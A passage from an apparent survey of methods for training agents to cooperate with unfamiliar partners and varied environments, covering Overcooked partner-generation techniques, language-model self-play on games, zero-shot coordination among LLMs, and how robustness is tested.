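Seventy-three people then played Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring with six kinds of agent. CECP earned significantly more than the other five, including CEC, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. E3T, which had earned more than CEC in the earlier study with people, was not among the six agents, so the two studies do not show whether E3T or CECP would earn more.

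CECP's advantage does not seem to come from unusually varied partners. On a scale that measures how differently partners act in the same situation, its population averaged 0.30 across the classic layouts, about the same as fictitious co-play's 0.31 and below another method's 0.43. Prediction clearly helped, because cross-play returns fell when Zhang and colleagues removed it.

A simple classifier could use the student's summary to tell whether the partner came from an early, middle or late point in training, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The same test on CEC agents showed no such improvement. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the student usually put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently leaving the partner to add the last onion to the other. With a poorly trained partner, it more often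 walked to the fuller pot and completed the soup itself.

Zhang and colleagues used the generator from Jha and colleagues, so the objection about familiar walls also applies to CECP. They note that the variety of both partners and kitchens limits CECP's performance.

### Varied partners from a single kitchen

A designer may not be able to change the environment at all. Kang and colleagues therefore leave the kitchen as it is and discourage partners from entering certain states. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, subtracts a penalty from the partner's reward:

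r̃ = r − α Σ 1 / (‖s − s̃‖ + ε)

Here s is the state the agents have just reached, the sum covers the blocked states s̃, α scales the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the agents get closer to a blocked state. If it discourages agents from using one side of Counter Circuit, for example, a partner may learn to carry onions around the other side, as it might in a kitchen with a different layout.

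Each round of training has four steps:

1. The method draws one or more blocked states from those that agents have visited before.
2. A partner policy, which receives the blocked states as part of its input, plays with a copy of itself and learns from the penalised reward.
3. The student plays with either its own copy or the partner policy, each half the time. It learns from the normal reward and does not know which states are blocked.
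4. The method updates its estimate of how much each blocked state costs.

Some states are essential to the task. A partner that avoids the only dish pile can't serve any soup, and the student would learn little from it. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the cost ΔV of blocking a state, meaning how much it lowers the expected return from the start of the episode. They then choose the state with a probability proportional to

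exp(−β ΔV)

where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. Suppose three states have costs of 0, 1 and 3. At first, each has a one-third chance of being blocked. By the end, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The student therefore meets very different partners early on and mostly competent ones later.

Kang and colleagues first tested the method in a game where four agents start in the centre of a grid and must reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious co-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and State-Blocked Coordination raised it to 957.

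The next table gives average cross-play returns in four Overcooked layouts.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State-Blocked Coordination had the highest return in all four layouts and needed 30 million training steps, a hundredth of what CEC used. The comparison with CEC is uneven because every other agent in the table trained in the layout where it was tested, while CEC's agents had not seen that layout before. Kang and colleagues also tuned their method's settings for each environment. Their results show that the method can prepare an agent for new partners in a layout it has trained in, using relatively few training steps.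 This is an easier task than the one CEC and CECP address.

In further tests in Counter Circuit, removing the partners that avoid blocked states cut the student's return from 168 to 38. Removing its practice with a copy of itself cut the return to 69, and blocking states with equal probability, regardless of their cost, cut it to 119. Blocking one state at a time usually worked best, because blocking several left the partners too little room to do the task.

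In a study with 40 people, State-Blocked Coordination earned the highest return in all five classic layouts, ahead of E3T and CEC. Its agents also had the fewest collisions per soup delivered, and participants rated them the smoothest to work with.

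## Generating partners as part of the curriculum

To supply a cooperative agent with varied training partners, some methods train a population in advance, and others alter the student's own policy during training. A teacher can then choose among these partners, as it would among levels, or train new ones that expose the student's weaknesses.

### Partners from separate training runs

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021, runs self-play several times with different random seeds. It saves copies of the agents at several points in each run, freezes them and trains the student with all of them. The separate runs may settle on different conventions, and the early copies serve as less skilled partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), for example, built a population of 36 partners from three saved copies of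 each of 12 policies.

Nothing in this procedure makes the runs differ. If 11 of 12 runs learn to circulate clockwise in Counter Circuit, the student gets little practice with the alternative. Maximum-entropy population training (MEP) therefore rewards partners for acting differently from one another. With π̄ for the average of all policies in the population, each partner learns from the reward

r̃ = r − α log π̄(a | s)

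An action earns a bonus if the population as a whole seldom takes it in that situation. Suppose the population is two cooks at a fork. If both always turn left, π̄ for that action is 1 and the bonus is 0. If they turn in opposite directions, π̄ is 0.5 for each direction and both cooks earn a bonus of 0.69α. The student then trains with the finished population and can meet harder partners more often. According to *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), this shifts the objective from the average partner towards the worst one.

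Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that different actions don't always amount to different plans. Two cooks could earn the bonus by waiting in different corners and otherwise do the same work. They add that a population with a separate policy for every strategy becomes impractical in complex tasks. Their method, GAMMA, instead trains a generative model on recorded games. The model summarises a partner's style as a list of numbers and predicts the partner's actions from it. Drawing new numbers for each episode produces a new partner, which can be a blend of recorded ones. The recordings can come from a population or from people, and both sources improved results in tests with human players.

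### Partners made from the student

E3T, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no population. Its partner is a mixture of the student's current policy π and a policy π_r that acts at random:

π_p = ε π_r + (1 − ε) π

The mixing coefficient ε sets the share of random behaviour. If ε is 0.5 and the student is certain what to do, the partner takes the same action with probability 0.5 + 0.5/6, or about 58%, because one random action in six matches.

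This takes much less compute than training a population. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues compared the methods, they gave 48 partners each to fictitious co-play and MEP, then trained the student for up to 100 million steps. E3T's student trained for 50 million steps and needed no partners beforehand.

However, E3T covers a narrower range of behaviour. Its partner follows the student's conventions with random mistakes, so it never consistently pursues a different plan. The best amount of randomness, ε, also depends on the layout. The recommended value is 0.5 in four of the classic Overcooked layouts but 0 in Forced Coordination, where the partner becomes an exact copy of the student.

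### Unsupervised Partner Design

Ruhdorfer and colleagues' Unsupervised Partner Design (UPD) removes the need to choose ε in advance. It generates many partners, tests them with the student and keeps the most useful ones:

1. For each candidate, UPD draws ε at random between 0 and 1.
2. It constructs the random policy π_r. Sometimes all six actions are equally likely. Otherwise UPD draws their probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that every combination adding up to 1 is equally likely. One candidate may therefore tend to move left and another to stand still.
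3. It mixes π_r with the student's policy, using the same formula as E3T.
4. The student plays ten episodes with the candidate, whose score is the variance of the returns.
5. UPD keeps the K candidates with the highest scores, and the student trains with partners drawn from this group.
6. After four rounds of training, UPD replaces the whole group.

In the Overcooked experiments, UPD generated 8,192 candidates at a time and kept 512, or one in 16. The invented example below keeps two of four candidates.

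| Candidate | ε | Bias | Returns in ten episodes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | None | 120 in eight, 100 in two | 116 | 64 |
| B | 0.40 | Left | 100 in five, 20 in five | 60 | 1,600 |
| C | 0.45 | None | 80 in five, 40 in five | 60 | 400 |
| D | 0.95 | None | 0 in eight, 20 in two | 4 | 64 |

UPD keeps B and C. Candidate A is almost a copy of the student, and D is so erratic that the pair hardly ever delivers soup. Suppose B's random policy moves left half the time and takes each of the other five actions 10% of the time. At a moment when the student would certainly move right, B moves right with a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% and left with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The student has to learn to cope with a partner that keeps drifting left. (Variance can also be high merely because a partner is unreliable.)

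During training, UPD favoured more random partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and partners more like the student in the three layouts that demand closer coordination. It also tended to select partners that leaned one way and later switch to partners that leaned the other way. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that the switch upsets the student's expectations and so raises the variance. If so, the score encourages practice with different conventions, although nobody programmed it to.

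In preliminary experiments with UPD, selecting the partners with the lowest returns favoured almost completely random partners, and learning stalled. UPD's generator does not ensure that partners are competent, since ε can be close to 1.

### How much the selection adds

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents in each of the five classic layouts with six random seeds. The test partners included planning agents based on human habits, agents that did only part of the task, agents that acted at random or stood still, and agents trained to be incompatible with one another. The table gives average returns from the 2025 preprint.

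| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 64.0 | 64.4 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 33.4 | 40.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 44.2 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 14.4 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| MEP | 100.5 | 136.2 | 40.3 | 12.7 | 48.8 | 67.8 |
| E3T | 101.3 | 127.9 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 76.8 |
| UPD without biased actions | 102.1 | 159.9 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 44.4 | 85.6 |
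| UPD without scoring | 106.9 | 164.0 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 45.7 | 90.0 |
| UPD | 108.1 | 181.4 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 94.4 |

UPD's average is 17.6 points above E3T's. The version without scoring, which draws its partners at random from the same generator, gains 13.2 of those points. About three quarters of the improvement comes from a wider range of partners, and the rest from choosing among them. The gain from choosing is uncertain because most of it comes from Asymmetric Advantages, where the standard deviations are 15.1 with scoring and 28.4 without. In Counter Circuit, scoring made no difference.

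Scoring also takes a lot of simulation. If each test episode lasts the full 400 steps, one search through 8,192 candidates takes about 33 million steps. A training run contains about 60 searches, so scoring takes roughly 2 billion steps, compared with 50 million for training. The simulator is fast enough for a run to finish within minutes, but in a slower environment a designer might reasonably skip the scoring and keep the generator.

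The comparison with population methods is less clear. Some of the test partners act at random or stand still, much like the candidates UPD generates, which may have favoured UPD. In Forced Coordination, fictitious co-play and MEP did slightly better than UPD. Ruhdorfer and colleagues wrote in the preprint that UPD consistently outperformed the other methods, but in the version presented at ICML in 2026 they more cautiously describe its performance as consistently strong compared with them. The conference version adds a foraging game, and the code released with it reproduces the preprint's result in Coordination Ring.

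The way designers create variety can matter more than UPD's small gain from scoring suggests. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, trained ten populations with different bonuses for intermediate steps, such as picking up a dish. Each population produced one student, and the final agent took the action that most of the ten students chose. In one Overcooked kitchen, the original method without varied bonuses scored 20.6. Adding a vote among ten of its students raised the score to 67.4. Random bonuses raised it to 85.6, and bonuses spread evenly over the possible range raised it to 131.4. Much of the improvement therefore came from voting. The test partners had also trained with random bonuses, so this method's agent, too, had trained with partners similar to those in the test.

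### A study with people

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also asked 12 people, aged 26 to 34, to play with agents trained by self-play, MEP, E3T and UPD. Each person played once with every agent in each of three layouts, 144 games in total. UPD earned significantly higher returns than each of the other methods, and participants found it more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating.

The sample was small, but the result makes it less likely that UPD succeeded only because of the artificial test partners. MEP and E3T swapped ranks when they played with people, so rankings from artificial partners are not always reliable. The study did not include UPD without scoring, so it is unknown whether people would notice the benefit of selecting partners.

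### Choosing a partner and a kitchen together

The joint version of UPD draws a kitchen and a partner at the same time, scores the pair by its scale-free variance (the variance of the returns divided by the square of their mean), and trains the student on the highest-scoring pairs. It can therefore match particular partners with particular kitchens, unlike Cross Environment Co-Play, which draws frozen partners and kitchens independently.

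Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested the joint version on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, using kitchens of 5 × 5 cells to save computation. They trained every method for a billion steps, then tested it with unfamiliar partners in kitchens held out of training.

| How training chose kitchens and partners | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 |
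| Random kitchens, self-play | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| Kitchens by learnability, E3T partner | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 |
| Joint UPD | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 |

Joint UPD did best in all three layouts. It averaged about 16% higher than random choice, whereas scoring had added only 5% when the kitchen was fixed. Selection may help more here because many of the random kitchens are unsolvable. But random kitchens with random partners did better than selected kitchens with an E3T partner, which again suggests that a wide range of partners matters a great deal.

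The experiment did not include a method that selected kitchens by learnability but drew partners at random, so it can't show how much scoring each kitchen and partner as a pair contributes. In Forced Coordination, even agents trained with joint UPD earned less than the 20 points awarded for a single soup.

### Partners that sabotage the task

UPD's partners differ in how reliable they are and which actions they prefer, but they have no plans of their own. To get partners with different plans, a designer can use BRDiv, which supplied some of UPD's test partners. It trains partners to work well with their own teammates and badly with other partners' teammates. For example, if one pair passes onions across the counter and another carries them around it, the pairs have learnt different conventions, and an agent from one will score badly with an agent from the other.

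A partner can score badly with a stranger more easily by learning to recognise when it isn't playing with its own teammate and then refusing to cooperate. For example, it might expect a particular opening move, known as a handshake, and block the kitchen if it doesn't see one. The student learns little from such a partner, because nothing the student does after missing the handshake earns a reward.

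Partners trained to maximise the student's regret can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues give an example in which both players receive the reward in the table.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Student plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, the student earns 5 whatever it does and has no regret. If the partner plays Y and the student chooses at random, the student earns 0.5 out of a possible 1, so its regret is 0.5. A partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y, although Y is worse for the team whatever the student does.

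CoMeDi, an earlier method, discourages sabotage by switching the partner's teammate during an episode. The partner plays with a stranger for a random number of steps, then with its own teammate. It learns from the rewards after the switch, so blocking the kitchen while the stranger is there lowers its own later rewards. Lauffer and colleagues instead require every partner to be a best response to at least one other policy. Wang and colleagues note that such a partner could still sabotage the task in states it never reaches with that policy.

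### ROTATE: difficult but competent partners

Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, trains new partners to target the student's current weaknesses. In each iteration, it freezes the student and trains a partner, together with that partner's best response, to increase the student's regret. It then adds the partner to a population and trains the student with partners drawn uniformly from that population.

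To keep the partners competent, ROTATE also rewards them for what they could earn with a suitable teammate. If V_BR is the return of the partner with its best response, the simplest version of this objective is

regret + λ V_BR

where λ sets the weight of competence. In the example above, X now scores 0 + 5λ and Y scores 0.5 + λ, so the partner prefers X as soon as λ exceeds 0.125. Wang and colleagues proved that a partner which maximises this objective satisfies

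V_BR ≥ [λ / (λ + 1)] R_max + [1 / (λ + 1)] R_min

R_max is the highest return any team can earn, and R_min is the lowest return any partner can produce with the current student. If R_max = 200 and R_min = 0, V_BR is at least 100 when λ = 1 and at least 150 when λ = 3.

This guarantee applies only from the start of the episode. The robot chef that stops for good when its partner comes too close still satisfies the guarantee, because the best response to it is to keep away. Suppose the best response earns 100, while the student comes too close and earns 10. If the robot kept working, the student would earn 60. Stopping raises the regret from 40 to 90 without lowering V_BR, so the objective rewards stopping.

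ROTATE therefore measures both regret and competence from states throughout the episode. With V_π(s) for the return that the student would earn with the partner from state s onwards, the partner maximises

J = E_student[(1 + λ₁) V_BR(s) − V_π(s)] + E_BR[(1 + λ₂) V_BR(s) − V_π(s)]

E_student is the average over states that the partner reaches with the student, and E_BR is the average over those it reaches with its best response. Just after the student has come too close, the robot can stop or keep working. If it stops, V_BR and V_π are both 0, and this state adds nothing to J. If it keeps working, the best response might still earn 50 and the student 30, which adds 20 + 50λ₁, so stopping results in a lower J. To estimate these values, ROTATE restarts the game from stored states or replaces one player with another in the middle of an episode.

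A corresponding theorem guarantees a minimum average competence over the states that the partner visits, so a partner could still sabotage the task in a few rare states. The theorem also assumes that training finds the partner with the highest possible J.

Wang and colleagues tested the objective in a game with five rounds. Two players earn 1 point if their choices of heads or tails match, and 0 if they differ. Either player can also choose sabotage, which loses the team 1 point and ends the game. Partners that maximised regret from the start of the game were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any of them.

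### Tests of ROTATE

In their Overcooked experiments, Wang and colleagues gave every method the same total number of environment steps, including those used to train partners. They tested the students with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each layout. These partners differed from those in the UPD experiments, so the returns from the two sets of experiments are not comparable.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
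|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 175 | 252 | 83 | 116 | 107 |
| CoMeDi | 145 | 168 | 72 | 112 | 104 |
| Fictitious co-play | 129 | 182 | 72 | 78 | 83 |
| BRDiv | 100 | 175 | 45 | 67 | 87 |
| Partners that minimise return | 108 | 259 | 65 | 78 | 36 |

ROTATE did best in every layout except Asymmetric Advantages. CoMeDi came close in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. It also avoids sabotage by making partners continue from states that a stranger has reached. BRDiv, which has no such protection, did worse than CoMeDi in every layout except Asymmetric Advantages.

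The most helpful partners were not always the best for training. In Counter Circuit, students did best with unfamiliar partners when λ₁ and λ₂ had intermediate values. Higher values improved results with training partners but worsened them with new ones. In a foraging game, however, higher values improved both. When ROTATE trained the student only with the latest partner instead of a population of partners, results fell in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, probably because the student forgot earlier conventions.

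ROTATE takes a lot of compute because every iteration trains a new partner and its best response from scratch. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone choose training partners differently. They look for a small set of policies that contains a good response to every possible partner, then generate partners that require the student to learn those responses.

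A partner can be competent and still be unable to adapt to the student during the game, as people do. ROTATE's partners, for instance, choose actions from the current state alone, so they cannot learn from what the student did earlier. *NestRL* (2026) examined this limitation in a foraging game. Students trained with fixed specialists succeeded in 93% to 95% of episodes with partners that did not adapt, but struggled with unfamiliar partners that did. NestRL first trains agents to adapt to the specialists, then uses those agents as the student's partners. Its students coordinated better with new adaptive partners in both the foraging game and Overcooked.

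## Language-model agents trained against each other

The agents can also be language models, neural networks that read and write text. In a text game, the model reads a description of the position and replies with some reasoning and a move. Because it has already learnt from a great deal of writing, it can attempt almost any game described to it. Designers still have to choose the games and co-players for reinforcement learning, but many use the games as practice for reasoning and measure success on tests of mathematics and science.

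### One training loop: SPIRAL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, picked three two-player zero-sum games by hand: tic-tac-toe for spatial reasoning, Kuhn Poker (a very small version of poker) for probability, and Simple Negotiation for bargaining. Training works as follows:

1. The program draws one of the three games at random.
2. The same model plays both seats, with instructions that tell it which player it is. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move.
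3. At the end, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. There are no earlier rewards.
4. The algorithm compares each player's reward with the recent average for that seat in that game. It then makes the replies of players who beat their average more probable.
5. The updated model plays both seats in the next round, so the co-player is always the latest version of the student.

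The fourth step corrects for unequal seats. For game G and player p, the algorithm keeps a running average b and calculates the advantage A from the reward R:

b_(G,p) ← α b_(G,p) + (1 − α) R_p

A_(G,p) = R_p − b_(G,p)

The decay rate α sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. Without separate averages for the two players, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its results on reasoning tests fell.

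Training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on three games for 400 steps raised its average score on eight tests that contained no games from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4, so the other two games added about one point. Training on more games improved play itself by a larger margin. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on three games won 59.5% of games across six games, three of them new to it, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on a single game.

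Part of the improvement may come from learning to give usable answers. Before training, the model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe against Gemini than a random player did. Models with more previous training also gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, gained 2.0 points.

Invalid moves can distort the results of some games more than others. In a competition with 944 language-model agents, *MINDGAMES* (2026) found that rankings in the deception game Secret Mafia partly reflected which agents survived their opponents' errors. Training agents on such a game may also reward them for surviving opponents' errors.

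### Learning opponents and frozen ones

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against three fixed opponents. Training collapsed against a random player. Training against the other two, both language models, helped at first, but the gains levelled off and reasoning improved less than in self-play. The model's win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, while in self-play its win rate against a version from 16 steps earlier stayed at 51% to 52%. Liu and colleagues take the steady rate as a sign that self-play keeps the challenge constant. However, a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against an earlier copy, so the reasoning scores are better evidence for self-play.

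*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) likewise found that an agent improved more through self-play than by training against weaker or stronger opponents. The agent won 57% of games against a random player and as few as 5% against a strong search program. Since 57% is close to an even match, the win rate alone can't explain why the agent improved less against the random player. The paper's explanation is that moves were less varied when the two sides differed in skill.

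*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added a cooperative game to the training set. Models trained by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, all chosen by hand, and were tested on harder related games. One model trained on all three games did well across the tests. It also raised the average score of a debating system of several language-model agents on seven reasoning tests from 72.5 to 76.0. Keeping a separate average for each seat mattered in the competitive games but made little difference in Hanabi, where the players share their reward.

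When Yuan and colleagues replaced self-play with a fixed expert opponent, the tic-tac-toe model scored 88 instead of 75 at tic-tac-toe when it moved first, but its score in Connect Four, which it had not practised, fell from 31 to 20. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored exactly 0 in all five other games. This suggests that it no longer produced valid moves in those games, which would be a different problem from learning one opponent's habits too well.

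Freezing the opponent still has advantages. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as a fixed bargaining opponent because this keeps rewards comparable and prevents the two sides from drifting into a degenerate strategy together, and because GPT-4.1 bargains well enough for the trained agent to learn from it.

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two choices directly. In one task, two agents divide books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The scenarios come from an existing benchmark and do not adapt to the agents. The table shows how often negotiations ended in agreement. The last row gives the figures for one of two separate models that learnt together.

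| Training partner | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning partner | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |

The agent trained with the frozen Qwen model had clearly adapted to that partner. The agent trained with DeepSeek performed no worse with GLM-5.2, which was new to it, so training with a strong frozen partner can be enough to prepare an agent for some unfamiliar ones. The agent trained with a learning partner reached more agreements with both outside models, and it did about as well for itself in deals with GLM-5.2 as the DeepSeek-trained agent did. But its agreement rate dropped by about 25 points when it negotiated with a copy of itself, which suggests that it and its training partner had developed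 their own conventions.

In a second task, a sales agent calls a customer and asks permission to follow up on a messaging app. Wang and colleagues tested each sales agent three times with each of 500 customer profiles, played by GPT-5.5. The agent trained with a customer that was also learning succeeded at least once with 89.6% of the profiles, compared with 84.6% for the agent trained with a frozen DeepSeek model. Training with a customer drawn at random from three frozen models gave 64.2%, less than training with any single frozen model. This is surprising because a wider range of partners usually helped in the kitchen experiments. Wang and colleagues suspect that what the agent learnt from one model interfered with what it learnt from another. They tested only one such pool, so the result does not show that training with a population is worse in general.

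In 20% of training iterations, the sales agent faced an older copy of the learning customer. The customer also updated half as often as the sales agent, with a lower learning rate. When Wang and colleagues removed both the older copies and the slower updates, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear which had prevented the collapse.

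### Generating the games

SPIRAL uses three games, few enough for people to write. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more, using templates based on those three. The templates' code assigns the rewards and keeps private information hidden, so the language model supplies only parts such as the legal moves and the winning condition. A second model then programs the same game from its written description. If the two programs give different outcomes in any test game, GameSmith rejects the game. Changes to the rules, size and notation bring the total to 336 variants.

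This set of games does not adapt to the student. The student first imitates a larger model playing the games against itself, then trains through self-play. With the number of example games held constant, imitating play from 23 families of games gave an average score of 63.5 on 13 reasoning tests, compared with 59.1 for four families. With all 29 families, using more than about 1,000 examples brought no further gain, so adding variety helped more than adding examples.

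Imitation accounted for most of the improvement. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the average from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. With only SPIRAL's games, the same two stages raised the average to 60.6 and then 62.5. On Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the four models tested, ordinary reasoning problems helped more than either set of games.

A large set of games causes a problem of its own, because each variant comes up too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. With those averages, self-play on the new games added only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues therefore combine the mean result ȳ of K other plays of the same game and seat with a prediction m based on the whole set of games:

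b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ)

They set κ to 4, so the two sources count equally when there are four other plays. In that case, if ȳ is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the comparison value b is 0.3. With this change, self-play added 2.4 points.

In SPADE, by contrast, the environments change with the student. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use one model both to write environments as Python programs and to learn in them. These are tasks for a single player, so the second learner is the teacher and there is no co-player. For each environment, the designer also writes a hint, and the student plays with and without it:

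estimated regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

The student with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. As in PAIRED, the regret estimate is 0 for solvable environments that are too hard even with this help. A hint that gives away too much would inflate the estimate, so the designer's instructions forbid revealing the exact answer. Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how close the student's win rate is to the 40–60% range, so the reward measures learnability as much as regret.

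The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning for models of three sizes.

| Training environments | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Written once by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE, a collection built by people | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

RLVE adjusts the difficulty of its environments, so a curriculum alone does not explain SPADE's lead over it. The diversity of SPADE's environments depends heavily on the documents it gives the designer, which are drawn at random from a large collection. Without them, a measure of diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04. Even late in training, the largest model won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the new environments.

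*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains a population of teachers and a population of students to avoid having one network both write problems and judge their difficulty. Each teacher earns its reward for problems that are hard for the student it is paired with. Both populations keep learning, and a replacement step periodically recombines what different members have learnt.

### Coordinating from a description

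A language model can read a game's rules and start playing with a partner it has never played with, whereas an agent trained from scratch in Overcooked must practise before it can cook. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in nine small cooperative games, without training on the tasks.

In one of them, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She can signal to him by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't change the pair's reward, or remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself, which reduces the reward by 5. A correct guess adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 10. If a stranger is equally likely to take "light on" to mean cat or dog, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Yet pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat,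 GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and both models' outputs described their own choice as natural.

Names influenced the models even when the names carried no information about the rewards. Calling the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, changed how often some models removed the wall. Other agents, which wrote a program for the whole game, often matched signals to animals in alphabetical order. This method fails if the partner reads the game in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

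The meanings of names can also help models coordinate. In a variant of another game, all the models matched A with 1 and C with 2, so they coordinated almost perfectly. Methods that ignore names cannot use this solution. But such cues can conflict with rewards. When one lever had a slightly higher reward than the others and a big red arrow marked a different one, some models chose the marked lever and others chose the one with the higher reward.

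*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results in Hanabi. When two different language models played together, their score fell between the scores that the weaker and stronger models each achieved with a copy of themselves. Agents trained from scratch, by contrast, often do much worse with unfamiliar partners. The agents in that study received elaborate prompts for the game, whereas Hayler and colleagues used simple ones because they thought independent developers were unlikely to share the same specialised set-up.

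These results change the purpose of training variety. A language model doesn't need thousands of kitchens to learn what a pot does, but it still has to learn when a convention is arbitrary. Hayler and colleagues tried to teach this by giving agents the same written instructions, which told them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The instructions reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made agents too cautious in games where partners could have formed a convention as they played. An automatic search over just two games found shorter instructions that worked better for Grok. Hayler and colleagues expect a wider range of games to produce more general instructions, in which case variety would still matter for finding them.

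It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning could teach the same caution. Yuan and colleagues scored their Hanabi agents only with copies of themselves, which cannot show whether their conventions would be incompatible with those of other partners. GameSmith already changes a game's notation between episodes, much as other-play relabels equivalent options, but all its games are zero-sum. Varying names and languages in cooperative games, with partners from separate training runs, would test whether a model can learn to rely on the meaning of words only when an unfamiliar partner is likely to interpret them the same way.

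## How robustness is tested and what the tests show

Tests of robustness replace the levels an agent trained on, its co-players or both. The table lists five common kinds.

| Test | What a good result shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out levels | The agent has not merely memorised its training levels | Levels unlike any the generator makes |
| Cross-play between seeds | Separate runs of one algorithm produce compatible agents | Conventions that all the runs share |
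| Agents from other algorithms | The agent copes with habits its own algorithm doesn't produce | Behaviour that none of the chosen agents has |
| Human partners | The agent works with the people who took part | People with other habits or more practice |
| Trained adversary | This adversary found no reliable way to win | Weaknesses it did not find |

Held-out levels usually come from the same generator as the training levels, so they leave out the same situations. In XLand, only a hand-designed task revealed that the agent had not learnt about traps. For many uses, the most important partners are people, but studies with human partners are small. The kitchen studies each had between 12 and 80 participants, who played in a few layouts.

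Most of these tests report an average. To look for the worst case, researchers can train an adversary, an agent that learns to beat one particular agent whose training has finished. If the adversary succeeds, the weakness is real, and others can replay the games.

### A shared convention can inflate cross-play

Suppose ten runs of one algorithm learn the game with two doors, which rewards a pair for choosing the same one. If k runs learn to go left, the average score over all pairs of different runs is

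[k(k − 1) + (10 − k)(9 − k)] / 90

The last column of the table gives the average score with outside partners, half of whom go left.

| Runs that go left | Cross-play score | Score with outside partners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

All ten runs might go left for a trivial reason, such as code that picks the first action listed whenever two look equally good. The cross-play score then more than doubles, although no agent has become better at working with strangers. A person, or an agent trained with another algorithm, could expose the problem by going right.

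Tournaments between algorithms have a similar weakness if the algorithms are too alike. For example, MAESTRO's agents had the best average return in LaserTag, but they played only against agents from closely related methods.

### Four games and up to 10,000 levels

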